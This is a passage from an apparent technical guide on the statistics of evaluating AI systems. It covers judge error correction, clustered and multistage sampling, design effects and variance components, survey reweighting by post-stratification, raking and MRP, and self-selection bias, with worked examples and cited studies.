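The correction is practical because an evaluator can measure $q_0$ and $q_1$ once and reuse them for other models. This is safe only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on each model's answers. For example, suppose model A fails 4.9% of the time and a better model, B, fails 4.0%. The judge catches 80% of both models' failures but wrongly flags 3% of A's good answers and 5% of B's. Correcting B's failure rate with the error rates measured on A gives 6.5%, which makes B appear worse than A.

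Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data when comparing two small language models on mathematics and biology exam questions. The study measured the judge's quality as $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. Using the same error rates for both models can produce a confident conclusion in the wrong direction, because the formula divides any mismatch by $J$, which magnifies it when $J$ is small. In simulations where $J$ was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was worse than no correction. Checking for a mismatch requires human labels for every model, which removes much of the saving.

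Changing a judge's instructions can also change its error rates. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples shown to a judge that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted too many answers, which raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. An equal skew towards rejection had no such effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge remained unreliable on individual answers. An evaluator who rewrites a judge's prompt should therefore draw a new random sample for human review before correcting the judge's results.

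## Sampling in stages: sites, users, tasks and repeated runs

The formulas for strata and automated scores assume that the evaluator can draw interactions one at a time from a log. A provider can do this with its own traffic, but someone studying an assistant across many employers usually can't. They have to get an organisation's permission, then recruit people who work there, then collect tasks from each person. Similarly, in countries without good address lists, statisticians running household surveys sample villages before households. Like the earlier design that sampled companies before their AI users, sampling in stages removes the need for a complete list. Yansaneh's *Overview of sample design issues for household surveys* notes that clustering the interviews also keeps costs down.

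AI evaluation adds a stage that household surveys lack, because each attempt at a task, or *run*, adds randomness of its own.

A *cluster* is a group of units that enter the sample together and tend to have similar results. One organisation's users form a cluster, and so do one user's conversations and the repeated runs of one task. Fifty conversations with one person usually contain less information about the population than one conversation with each of fifty people.

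The way the evaluator selects users also affects what the sample estimates. In the invented week from an earlier section, 900 light users had 2 conversations each and 100 heavy users had 82 each. If every user has the same chance of selection and the evaluator takes two conversations from each, the plain average estimates the user average, 1.4%. Yansaneh describes the usual alternative, *sampling with probability proportional to size*. Let $M_i$ be user $i$'s number of conversations and $M$ the total. The evaluator selects $a$ users with probability proportional to $M_i$, then takes $m$ conversations from each, so every conversation has inclusion probability

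$$\pi = \frac{a M_i}{M} \times \frac{m}{M_i} = \frac{am}{M}$$

With 100 users and two conversations from each, a heavy user has an 82% chance of selection and a light user 2%, but every conversation has a 2% chance. The plain average now estimates the conversation rate, 4.28%.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, measures how alike the results within a cluster are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters:

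$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{between}}{\sigma^2_{between} + \sigma^2_{within}}$$

If all users have the same failure rate, $\rho$ is 0. If each user's conversations all succeed or all fail together, $\rho$ is 1.

Suppose the sample has $a$ users with $m$ conversations each, or $n = am$ in total. Each result has variance $S^2$, and two results from the same user have covariance $\rho S^2$. Results from different users are independent. The variance of the sum therefore contains $n$ variances and $n(m-1)$ covariances, because each conversation pairs with $m-1$ others from the same user. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

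$$V(\bar{y}) = \frac{nS^2 + n(m-1)\rho S^2}{n^2} = \frac{S^2}{n}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, the variance of the estimate under the actual design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. With 5,000 conversations, $\rho = 0.2$ and a failure rate of 5%, three designs compare as follows.

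| Users | Conversations each | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 5,000 | 0.31 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.8 | 2,778 | 0.41 points |
| 100 | 50 | 10.8 | 463 | 1.01 points |

As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches $a/\rho$, which is 500 for 100 users. A million more conversations from the same 100 users would therefore increase the effective sample size by at most 37.

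Clustering can reduce the effective sample size just as much in real evaluations. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The intraclass correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much precision as 407 independent ones.

The value of $\rho$ depends on the outcome. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong report in *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey* that in household surveys it is often below 0.01 for demographic variables but can reach 0.2 or 0.3 for socio-economic ones. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, warn against automatically reusing one survey's design effect to plan another. Even within one dataset, the effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated. In an experiment from *The Exceedance Design Effect*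 (2026), the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile.

Whether similar results within a group call for an adjustment depends on how researchers sampled the data or assigned treatments. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and co-authors showing this. If a provider draws 5,000 conversations individually at random from its whole log, the simple random sampling formula holds, even though some come from the same user.

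### Clustered standard errors

Many benchmarks contain clusters too, such as several questions about one passage of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error that allows for this without estimating $\rho$. With $s_{ic}$ the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$ and $\bar{s}$ the average score,

$$SE_{clustered} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big[\sum_{i \in c} (s_{ic} - \bar{s})\Big]^2}$$

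The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If a model does badly on every question about one passage, the deviations accumulate instead of cancelling. Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column follows from the ratio of the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective sample size |
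|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise average.

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and reports that, with 11 to 20, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Position* (2025), which argues against using large-sample formulas for small evaluations, recommends a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate.

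A simpler remedy is to widen the interval according to the number of clusters. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a text classifier with 90% accuracy on samples of 20 people with about 30 texts each. Intervals that used only the effective sample size contained the true accuracy 93.0% of the time. Also taking the multiplier from the $t$ distribution, instead of using the usual 1.96, raised coverage to 94.7%. The degrees of freedom are the number of people minus the number of strata, so the multiplier for 20 people in one stratum is 2.09.

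### The best number of conversations per user

Taking one conversation per user minimises the design effect, but recruiting users costs money. Suppose each new user costs $C_1$ and each conversation $C_2$. The total cost is then $a(C_1 + mC_2)$. For a fixed budget, the best $m$ minimises the product of cost and variance. Leaving out constants, the part of that product that depends on $m$ is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,C_1}{m} + \rho\, C_2\, m$$

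The first term falls as $m$ grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest where the two are equal:

$$m_{opt} = \sqrt{\frac{C_1}{C_2}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

Suppose recruiting a user costs $45, grading a conversation costs $5, and $\rho$ is 0.2. The best number of conversations per user is then $\sqrt{9 \times 4}$, or 6. A budget of $15,000 buys the following.

| Conversations per user | Users | Conversations | Effective sample size |
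|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 6 | 200 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 10 | 157 | 1,570 | 561 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 231 |

The design with the most conversations gives the least precise estimate. A provider sampling its own logs can add a user with almost no extra work, so it should usually take one conversation from each user.

The formula is only a rough guide because $\rho$ and the costs are uncertain, and each outcome has its own $\rho$. However, moderate departures from the optimum reduce efficiency only slightly. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong describe a survey in Laos that took 15 households per village, mainly for practical reasons. Adding a rural village cost about $149 and adding a household about $24. If $\rho$ was 0.10, the optimum was 8 households per village, and the actual design was still 89% as efficient as the optimum. If $\rho$ was 0.25, the optimum was 4 and the figure fell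 to 70%.

### Four sources of variance

With all four stages, the variance of the average has a component for each. Let the sample have $n_s$ sites, $n_u$ users per site, $n_t$ tasks per user and $n_r$ runs per task. If the evaluator draws at random at each stage from a much larger group, then

$$V(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{n_s n_u} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{n_s n_u n_t} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_s n_u n_t n_r}$$

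Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between sites, $\sigma_u^2$ between users within a site, $\sigma_t^2$ between one user's tasks, and $\sigma_r^2$ between runs of one task. Adding runs shrinks only the $\sigma_r^2$ term, while adding sites shrinks all four.

Suppose the failure rate is 10% and the variance of a single result is 0.09, made up of 0.003 from sites, 0.012 from users, 0.045 from tasks and 0.030 from runs. The site component is the smallest, but it contributes the most to the error of the average. In the table, each design after the first doubles the number of graded answers from 1,000 to 2,000 in a different way.

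| Design | Sites | Users per site | Tasks per user | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 2.09 points |
| More runs | 10 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 2.05 |
| More tasks | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 1.99 |
| More users | 10 | 40 | 5 | 1 | 1.92 |
| More sites | 20 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 1.47 |

With ten sites, the standard error can't fall below 1.73 points, however many runs the evaluator adds.

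Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured this correlation between runs in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They had AI agents make 64 attempts at each question they used from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need reasoning and tools. On the 26 hardest questions, $\rho$ was 0.304 for a version of GPT-4o with web search, so about 70% of the variance came from inconsistency between runs. By the design effect formula, the 1,664 answers were still worth only about 83 independent ones. For GPT-5, $\rho$ was 0.629 and the answers were worth about 41 independent ones. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret a high $\rho$ as a sign that an agent is consistent, but it also means that repeated runs add little to an estimate of average accuracy.

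In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared ways of spending a fixed budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as first adding questions and then varying the prompt wording. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice among three automated judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Only adding judges reduces that part of the variance, so adding questions does not help. Using three judges and three prompt wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the usual design. Using five wordings and running everything eight times cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the usual cost.

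Repeated runs are much more useful for comparing two models on the same questions. If the same questions are hard for both models, differences in difficulty largely cancel in the comparison, while each model's randomness between runs does not. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that run-to-run variation usually exceeds question-to-question variation in paired comparisons. In one comparison of two models in training on 500 coding tasks, averaging 36 runs would cut the standard error of the difference by about three quarters. Variation between questions still limits how far the standard error can fall. This variation is smaller for similar models, so repeated runs may help less when the models differ greatly.

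### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, make the choice of variance components explicit for benchmarks. Their report, NIST AI 800-3, is the source of the background section's distinction between benchmark accuracy (on fixed items) and generalized accuracy (on all similar items). For $N$ items with $K$ runs each, the two variances are

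$$V_{benchmark} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{NK}, \qquad V_{generalized} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{NK}$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is now the variance between items. Benchmark accuracy has no such term because the items never change. Suppose a model averages 75% on 200 items, and two thirds of the variance lies between items.

| Runs per item | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
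|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.5 |

The common method, dividing the standard deviation of the scores by $\sqrt{N}$, gives a standard error of 3.1 points for a single run. NIST notes that the method is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide.

Keller and colleagues also use *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate the ability of AI models and the difficulty of items together. In a simple version, the probability $p_{ij}$ that model $j$ answers item $i$ correctly satisfies

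$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_j + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0, \sigma_b^2)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is how easy the item is. They tested this approach on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. It gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to plain averages, with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on further assumptions, such as a normal distribution of item difficulty in the version above. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

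The item estimates can also help design a sample. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' results. Stratifying by those labels would therefore do little to reduce variance.

Mixed models also suit studies with people. In Google's *LearnLM* (2024), participants playing the role of learners used each AI tutor several times, and the researchers fitted hierarchical regressions to avoid treating repeated measurements from one person as independent.

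### Items that nobody sampled

Generalized accuracy assumes that items were drawn at random from a larger population, but nobody drew them that way. Miller calls this population "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". *Caveats for using statistical significance tests in research assessments* (2011) repeats an objection by the statisticians Berk and Freedman that such a "super-population" is circular, because it is defined as whatever population the data would have come from if the data were a random sample.

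The objection applies to many benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the review found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 73% that did not rely on convenience sampling did not necessarily use random sampling.

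Reporting only benchmark accuracy avoids the objection, but few readers care about the benchmark's exact questions. Reporting generalized accuracy as a conditional result is more useful. Its interval shows how much the score would vary if the items were random draws from a population of similar items. The interval excludes error from differences between those items and the tasks people bring to the system. It may also be too narrow if a few authors wrote most of the items, since each author's questions may form a cluster. The next example does not need an imaginary population, because it assumes the evaluator draws workplaces, users and tasks at random from real lists.

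### A layout for twelve workplaces

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two assistants, A and B, in the workplace. The evaluator treats hospitals, law firms and software companies as three strata and draws four workplaces at random from each. At each workplace, the evaluator draws eight new and eight experienced users, then four recent requests from each user's work. Both assistants answer every request twice, which gives 3,072 answers to grade.

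For each assistant, the table uses the variance components from the earlier example. It assumes that the site, user and task effects are correlated at 0.8 between the two assistants, and that the gap between new and experienced users is the same everywhere. The margins use multipliers of 2.26 for the first three rows and 2.45 for the last, to allow for the small number of workplaces.

| Estimate or comparison | Standard error | 95% margin |
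|---|---|---|
| One assistant's overall failure rate | 2.0 points | ±4.5 points |
| Assistant A against assistant B | 1.4 | ±3.1 |
| New against experienced users, same assistant | 2.4 | ±5.4 |
| Hospitals against law firms, same assistant | 4.8 | ±12 |

The comparison between assistants is the most precise because both answer the same requests, so much of the variation between workplaces, users and tasks cancels. If the evaluator instead gave each assistant to six workplaces and graded the same number of answers, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.9 points. *Who Gets Named* makes the same point about its four models. All of them answered every prompt, so clustering by prompt made comparisons between models more precise, and widening the intervals for those comparisons by the design effect would have been a mistake.

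The comparison between new and experienced users is reasonably precise because both groups work at the same sites. However, it can't show that experience causes any difference between them, since the two groups may bring different requests. The design also can't show whether either assistant improves people's work, because everyone in the sample uses one.

Comparing hospitals with law firms is much harder, because the sample has only four workplaces per sector and the differences between workplaces do not cancel. The study would detect only a very large gap. Sampling twelve workplaces per sector would cut the margin of error from 11.8 points to about 6, while tripling the number of runs would cut it only to 11.6.

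## Reweighting samples that do not match the population

The workplace design in the last section draws users at random, but most data on what people think of AI come from those who joined a panel, visited a website or clicked a button. These samples contain too many people from some groups and too few from others. Survey researchers correct for this after collection by giving more weight to people from the underrepresented groups. How well this works depends on how closely the people in the sample resemble the rest of their group, which researchers can't check from the sample alone.

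### Post-stratification

*Post-stratification* averages the results within each group, then combines those averages using the groups' shares of the population:

$$\hat{\theta}_{ps} = \sum_h W_h\,\bar{y}_h$$

Here $W_h$ is group $h$'s population share, which the evaluator has to get from a census, a survey or a log. The formula is the same as for the stratified mean, but the evaluator did not draw the people in each group at random. According to *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (2021), the estimate is unbiased when, within each group, whether people respond is unrelated to what they would answer.

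Suppose a panel of 1,000 people rates an AI assistant. The two right-hand columns give each age group's share of two possible target populations.

| Age group | Share of panel | Satisfied | Share of AI users | Share of general population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 60% | 80% | 35% | 30% |
| Middle-aged | 30% | 70% | 35% | 32% |
| Older | 10% | 50% | 30% | 38% |
| **Estimated satisfaction** | **74%** | | **67.5%** | **65.4%** |

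The raw figure is too high because young people are the most satisfied and make up most of the panel. The two weighted figures use the same 1,000 answers and differ only in the population they are weighted to match, so a larger panel would not remove the difference between them. A developer interested in its customers would want the AI-user figure, while a government planning to offer the assistant to everyone would want the general-population figure. Using it this way assumes that older people who have never used AI would react like the older people on the panel.

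No complete list of AI users exists, so the share in each age group usually comes from a survey that has its own errors. If older people made up 25% of AI users instead of 30%, and young people made up 40%, the estimate would rise by 1.5 points.

Weighting also reduces precision. Each older panel member has a weight of 0.30/0.10, or 3, so 100 people determine 30% of the AI-user estimate. With $w_i$ the weight of person $i$ and $p_h$ group $h$'s share of the sample, Kish's formula for the effective sample size is

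$$n_{eff} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{n}{\sum_h W_h^2/p_h}$$

This gives an effective sample size of about 661 for the AI-user target and 517 for the general population. *balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for survey weighting, notes that the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. They are related here, but the approximation is still close. The standard error of the 67.5% estimate is 1.85 points, compared with 1.82 for a simple random sample of 661.

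The loss of precision depends mostly on which groups are too small. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) measures mismatch as the share of a sample that would have to change groups to match the population. The mismatch between the panel and the AI-user target is 25%. A panel that was 22.5% young, 22.5% middle-aged and 55% older would have the same mismatch but an effective sample size of about 798, because none of its groups is as underrepresented.

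In AI benchmarks, evaluators sometimes know the population shares exactly. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite test questions in the styles of many different people, and discarded rewrites that had lost information needed for the answer. Because the remaining questions could be easier or harder than the full set, the researchers sorted the original questions into ten groups by difficulty and weighted the remaining ones so that each group counted in its original proportion.

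Evaluators can weight human raters in the same way. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025), models that detect offensive language performed worse when the people who labelled their training data did not match the population. Copying labels from underrepresented raters improved the models' calibration without collecting new ones.

### Raking

Post-stratifying on several traits requires the population share of every combination of traits, and enough people in the sample with each combination. Both quickly become hard to obtain as traits are added. Hadfield and Konya examined the Global Dialogues, a survey of attitudes to AI with about 1,000 people per wave. The mismatch between the sample and the population was only 1% by gender but 66% by combinations of country, gender and age. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 would have a mismatch of about 21% on those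 combinations, because there are more than 2,000 of them.

*Raking* needs only the shares for each trait separately. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (2020) describes it as post-stratifying on one trait at a time and cycling through the traits until all of them match. At each step, everyone in category $g$ of the current trait gets a new weight:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \times \frac{N_g}{\sum_{j \in g} w_j}$$

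For the five variables in the section on strata, raking requires 28 population shares instead of 2,880.

In this example, 40% of the population is young and 30% uses AI for work. The table shows the weighted number of people in each cell, out of 1,000.

| Step | Young, work | Young, personal | Older, work | Older, personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 400 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| After matching age | 267 | 133 | 150 | 450 |
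| After matching use | 192 | 160 | 108 | 540 |
| After many rounds | 208 | 192 | 92 | 508 |

The final weights match the population on both traits, but they preserve the sample's strong association between being young and using AI for work. If age and use are unrelated in the population, older people who use AI for work make up 18% of the population but 9% of the weighted sample. Suppose 40% of them are satisfied, compared with 80% of everyone else. The raked estimate of satisfaction is then 76.3%, while the true figure is 72.8%. This error would disappear if satisfaction were the sum of an age effect and a use effect.

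Raking also does little to reduce bias if the traits used for weighting are only weakly related to the outcome. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. Official statistics cover those traits well, but people's opinions of an AI assistant may depend more on their experience with AI, which a census does not record.

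### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

*Multilevel regression and post-stratification* (MRP) is designed for samples with few or no people in many cells. It fits a statistical model to all the answers, predicts the outcome in every cell, and averages the predictions using population counts. With cells defined by age, language and task, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \beta_0 + a_{age[j]} + b_{lang[j]} + c_{task[j]}, \qquad \hat{\theta}_{MRP} = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat{p}_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

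where $p_j$ is the chance that a person in cell $j$ is satisfied and $N_j$ is the number of such people in the population. The model treats the age effects as draws from a normal distribution whose spread it estimates from the data, and does the same for languages and tasks. This pulls estimates for small groups towards the average, which statisticians call *partial pooling*.

A simplified example shows how far a group's estimate moves toward the overall average. Suppose 60% of people are satisfied overall and the rate varies between groups with a standard deviation of 10 points. The estimate for a group of $n$ people then gives a weight of about $n/(n+24)$ to the group's own result and the rest to the overall average. If all four people in a tiny group are satisfied, the group's estimate is 66%. A group of 240 with 70% satisfied gets 69%, and an empty group gets 60%. *Improving multilevel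 regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) notes that researchers using simple post-stratification usually deal with empty groups by merging them with others or by matching each trait separately.

However, MRP needs the population count for every cell. It helps when cells have few respondents, but with AI users the bigger problem is often that the population counts are missing. It also assumes that everyone in a cell is equally likely to enter the sample, and *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) warns that its validity depends on the choice of cells and on the model. Some other methods are *doubly robust*, meaning that they work as long as either the model of the outcome or the model of who responds is correct. According to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), nobody has shown this for MRP.

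### HUMAINE: preferences weighted to the census

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, applied a method closely related to MRP to people's preferences between AI models. Their study, HUMAINE, covers 28 models and 23,404 participants in the US and the UK. They recruited participants through their employer, Prolific, and aimed for similar numbers in 22 overlapping groups, each defined by country and one other trait (age, ethnicity or political affiliation).

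Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities such as communication style. This produced 119,890 judgments, or about 24,000 comparisons with five judgments each.

The statistical model gives each AI model $i$ a baseline skill $\theta_i$ and an adjustment $u$ for each demographic group. When a rater compares models $i$ and $j$, the advantage of $i$ is

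$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_j)$$

where $\Delta u_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The chance that $i$ wins is $e^{\eta}/(e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu)$, and $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Partial pooling keeps the adjustments small unless the data support larger ones. Petrova and colleagues then average the adjustments using census shares $w_g$, one trait at a time:

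$$\theta_i^{pop} = \theta_i + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\Big(\sum_{g} w_g^{age}u_{i,g}^{age} + \sum_{g} w_g^{eth}u_{i,g}^{eth} + \sum_{g} w_g^{pol}u_{i,g}^{pol}\Big)$$

The choice of shares can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has a baseline score of 0.30, with adjustments of +0.12 for young people, 0 for middle-aged people and −0.12 for older people. With the panel's 60/30/10 age mix, it scores 0.36 and ranks above another model that scores 0.32 with every age group. With the general population's 30/32/38 mix, it scores 0.29 and ranks below that model.

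Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Newer models have since overtaken the 2025 leaders, so the differences between raters are probably the more lasting result. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth among the same age groups.

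Some of this movement must be due to chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and small errors can reorder them. But chance should affect the ethnic and political rankings about as much, so it is unlikely to explain why the age figure is twice as large.

The population estimates are less reliable. Census weights give more influence to older Prolific members, but a 65-year-old who takes paid online studies is probably more at ease with technology than most people of that age. If so, HUMAINE would understate the differences between age groups. The weights also do not correct for participants' choice of topics, which affects the results. About 71.5% of conversations were requests for information and only 2.4% were technical assistance, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model programmers would prefer.

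The census is also the wrong target for studies of AI users. Neither country's census asks about party, so the political shares must come from another source, such as polls. Petrova and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could replace the census shares with shares for AI users if they had good ones.

The model also adds the effects of age, ethnicity and politics without interactions. If older Hispanic Democrats have preferences that differ from the sum of the three adjustments, the model can't represent them, and the population score may be wrong in the same way as the raked estimate above. Some simplification was unavoidable because the traits form 96 combinations across the two countries and 28 models form 378 pairs, which leaves fewer than one comparison per pair in each combination. Partially pooled interaction terms could still have shown whether the simplification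 matters.

### When the answer affects who responds

Weighting corrects the mix of groups, but not a difference between respondents and non-respondents within a group. If dissatisfied people of every age were twice as likely to respond as satisfied ones, weighting the three age groups would still leave dissatisfied people overrepresented.

| Age group | Truly satisfied | Satisfied among respondents |
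|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 66.7% |
| Middle-aged | 70% | 53.8% |
| Older | 50% | 33.3% |

If the respondents are again 60% young, 30% middle-aged and 10% older, the raw figure is 59.5%. Post-stratifying to AI users lowers it to 52.2%. The true figure is 67.5%, so weighting nearly doubles the error, from 8.0 points to 15.3. The raw sample contains too many young people, who tend to be satisfied, and too many dissatisfied people of every age. These two errors partly cancel in the raw figure, but weighting removes only the first.

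#### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the error of an unweighted sample mean. Let $R_k$ be 1 if person $k$ responds and 0 otherwise, and let $f = n/N$ be the share who respond. The sample mean is the population average of $R_kY_k$ divided by $f$, so its error is

$$\bar{y} - \bar{Y} = \frac{\overline{RY}}{f} - \bar{Y} = \frac{\overline{RY} - f\,\bar{Y}}{f} = \frac{\text{Cov}(R,Y)}{f}$$

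A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Therefore

$$\bar{y} - \bar{Y} = \rho_{R,Y} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_Y$$

The correlation $\rho_{R,Y}$ between responding and the outcome measures the quality of the data. The other two factors reflect how much of the population responded and how much the outcome varies. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded answers are accurate.

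Even a tiny correlation can cause a large error. Suppose an assistant gives a million replies, 67.5% of which satisfy the user. Users rate 0.5% of the replies they like and 1% of those they don't. This produces 6,625 ratings, of which 50.9% are positive, so the error is 16.6 points. The correlation is only −0.029. Setting the squared error equal to the variance of a simple random sample gives

$$n_{eff} \approx \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\text{error}^2} = \frac{0.219}{0.166^2} \approx 8$$

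The 6,625 ratings are therefore about as accurate as eight replies chosen at random. With 100 million replies and the same behaviour, the error would still be 16.6 points, but the reported standard error would be a tenth as large. More data make researchers surer of a wrong answer, which Meng calls the "Big Data Paradox". In a simple random sample, the average of $\rho_{R,Y}^2$ is $1/(N-1)$, so the correlation shrinks as the population grows, but nothing in self-selection makes it shrink.

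Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to a survey and saying one would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. With that correlation, responses from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The Literary Digest's 2.4 million ballots, which missed Roosevelt's share of the vote by 20 points, were as accurate as a random sample of about six.

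Researchers can't estimate $\rho_{R,Y}$ from the sample alone, because $R$ equals 1 for everyone in it. They need an outside measurement, such as an election result. Post-stratification doesn't remove the need for one. Applying the identity within each group gives the error that remains after weighting:

$$\hat{\theta}_{ps} - \bar{Y} = \sum_h W_h\,\rho_h\sqrt{\frac{1-f_h}{f_h}}\;\sigma_h$$

This is zero only if responding is unrelated to the outcome within every group, or if the groups' errors happen to cancel.

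#### The 2021 vaccine surveys

American surveys of COVID-19 vaccination later provided an unusually clear test, because health authorities kept a separate count of doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with two large surveys. One, by the Delphi group and Facebook, received about 250,000 responses a week. The other, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, received about 75,000.

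In May 2021, the Delphi-Facebook survey overestimated the share of US adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by 17 percentage points, and the Household Pulse survey overestimated it by 14. Delphi-Facebook had 250,000 responses, for which the simple random sampling formula gives a standard error of about 0.1 points. Its actual error was roughly 170 times as large, and its effective sample size was below 10. An online panel run by Axios and Ipsos had about 1,000 responses but recruited more carefully, and its estimate was much closer.

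Both large surveys used weights. Delphi-Facebook adjusted for age and gender but not for education or race, which may explain part of its error. Household Pulse also adjusted for education and race, but its estimate was still 14 points too high, probably because vaccinated people were more willing to respond than unvaccinated people with the same recorded traits.

### Votes in public arenas

Chatbot Arena, later known as LMArena, is a website where anyone can write a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the platform picks the models and reveals their names only after the vote. Visitors therefore can't vote on a model's reputation or choose which models to rate. This makes the comparisons fairer, but it doesn't make the voters or their prompts representative.

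The public data also lack the information needed to correct the mix of voters. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the data do not identify voters and that one person may have voted many times. An evaluator therefore can't weight votes by age or country, or even give each voter equal influence.

The data record each prompt's language and type of task, so the votes can be reweighted by use. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes on coding prompts and 45% on other prompts. If coding makes up 30% of the votes, the model wins 49.5% overall. Reweighting the votes to match a population in which coding is 5% of use lowers its win rate to 45.8%.

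Selection may also depend on the outcome, because visitors can read two answers and leave without voting. If they mostly vote when one answer is much better, the votes will exaggerate how often users notice a difference. The voters also change over time, so a model's results in different months may reflect different groups of people.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

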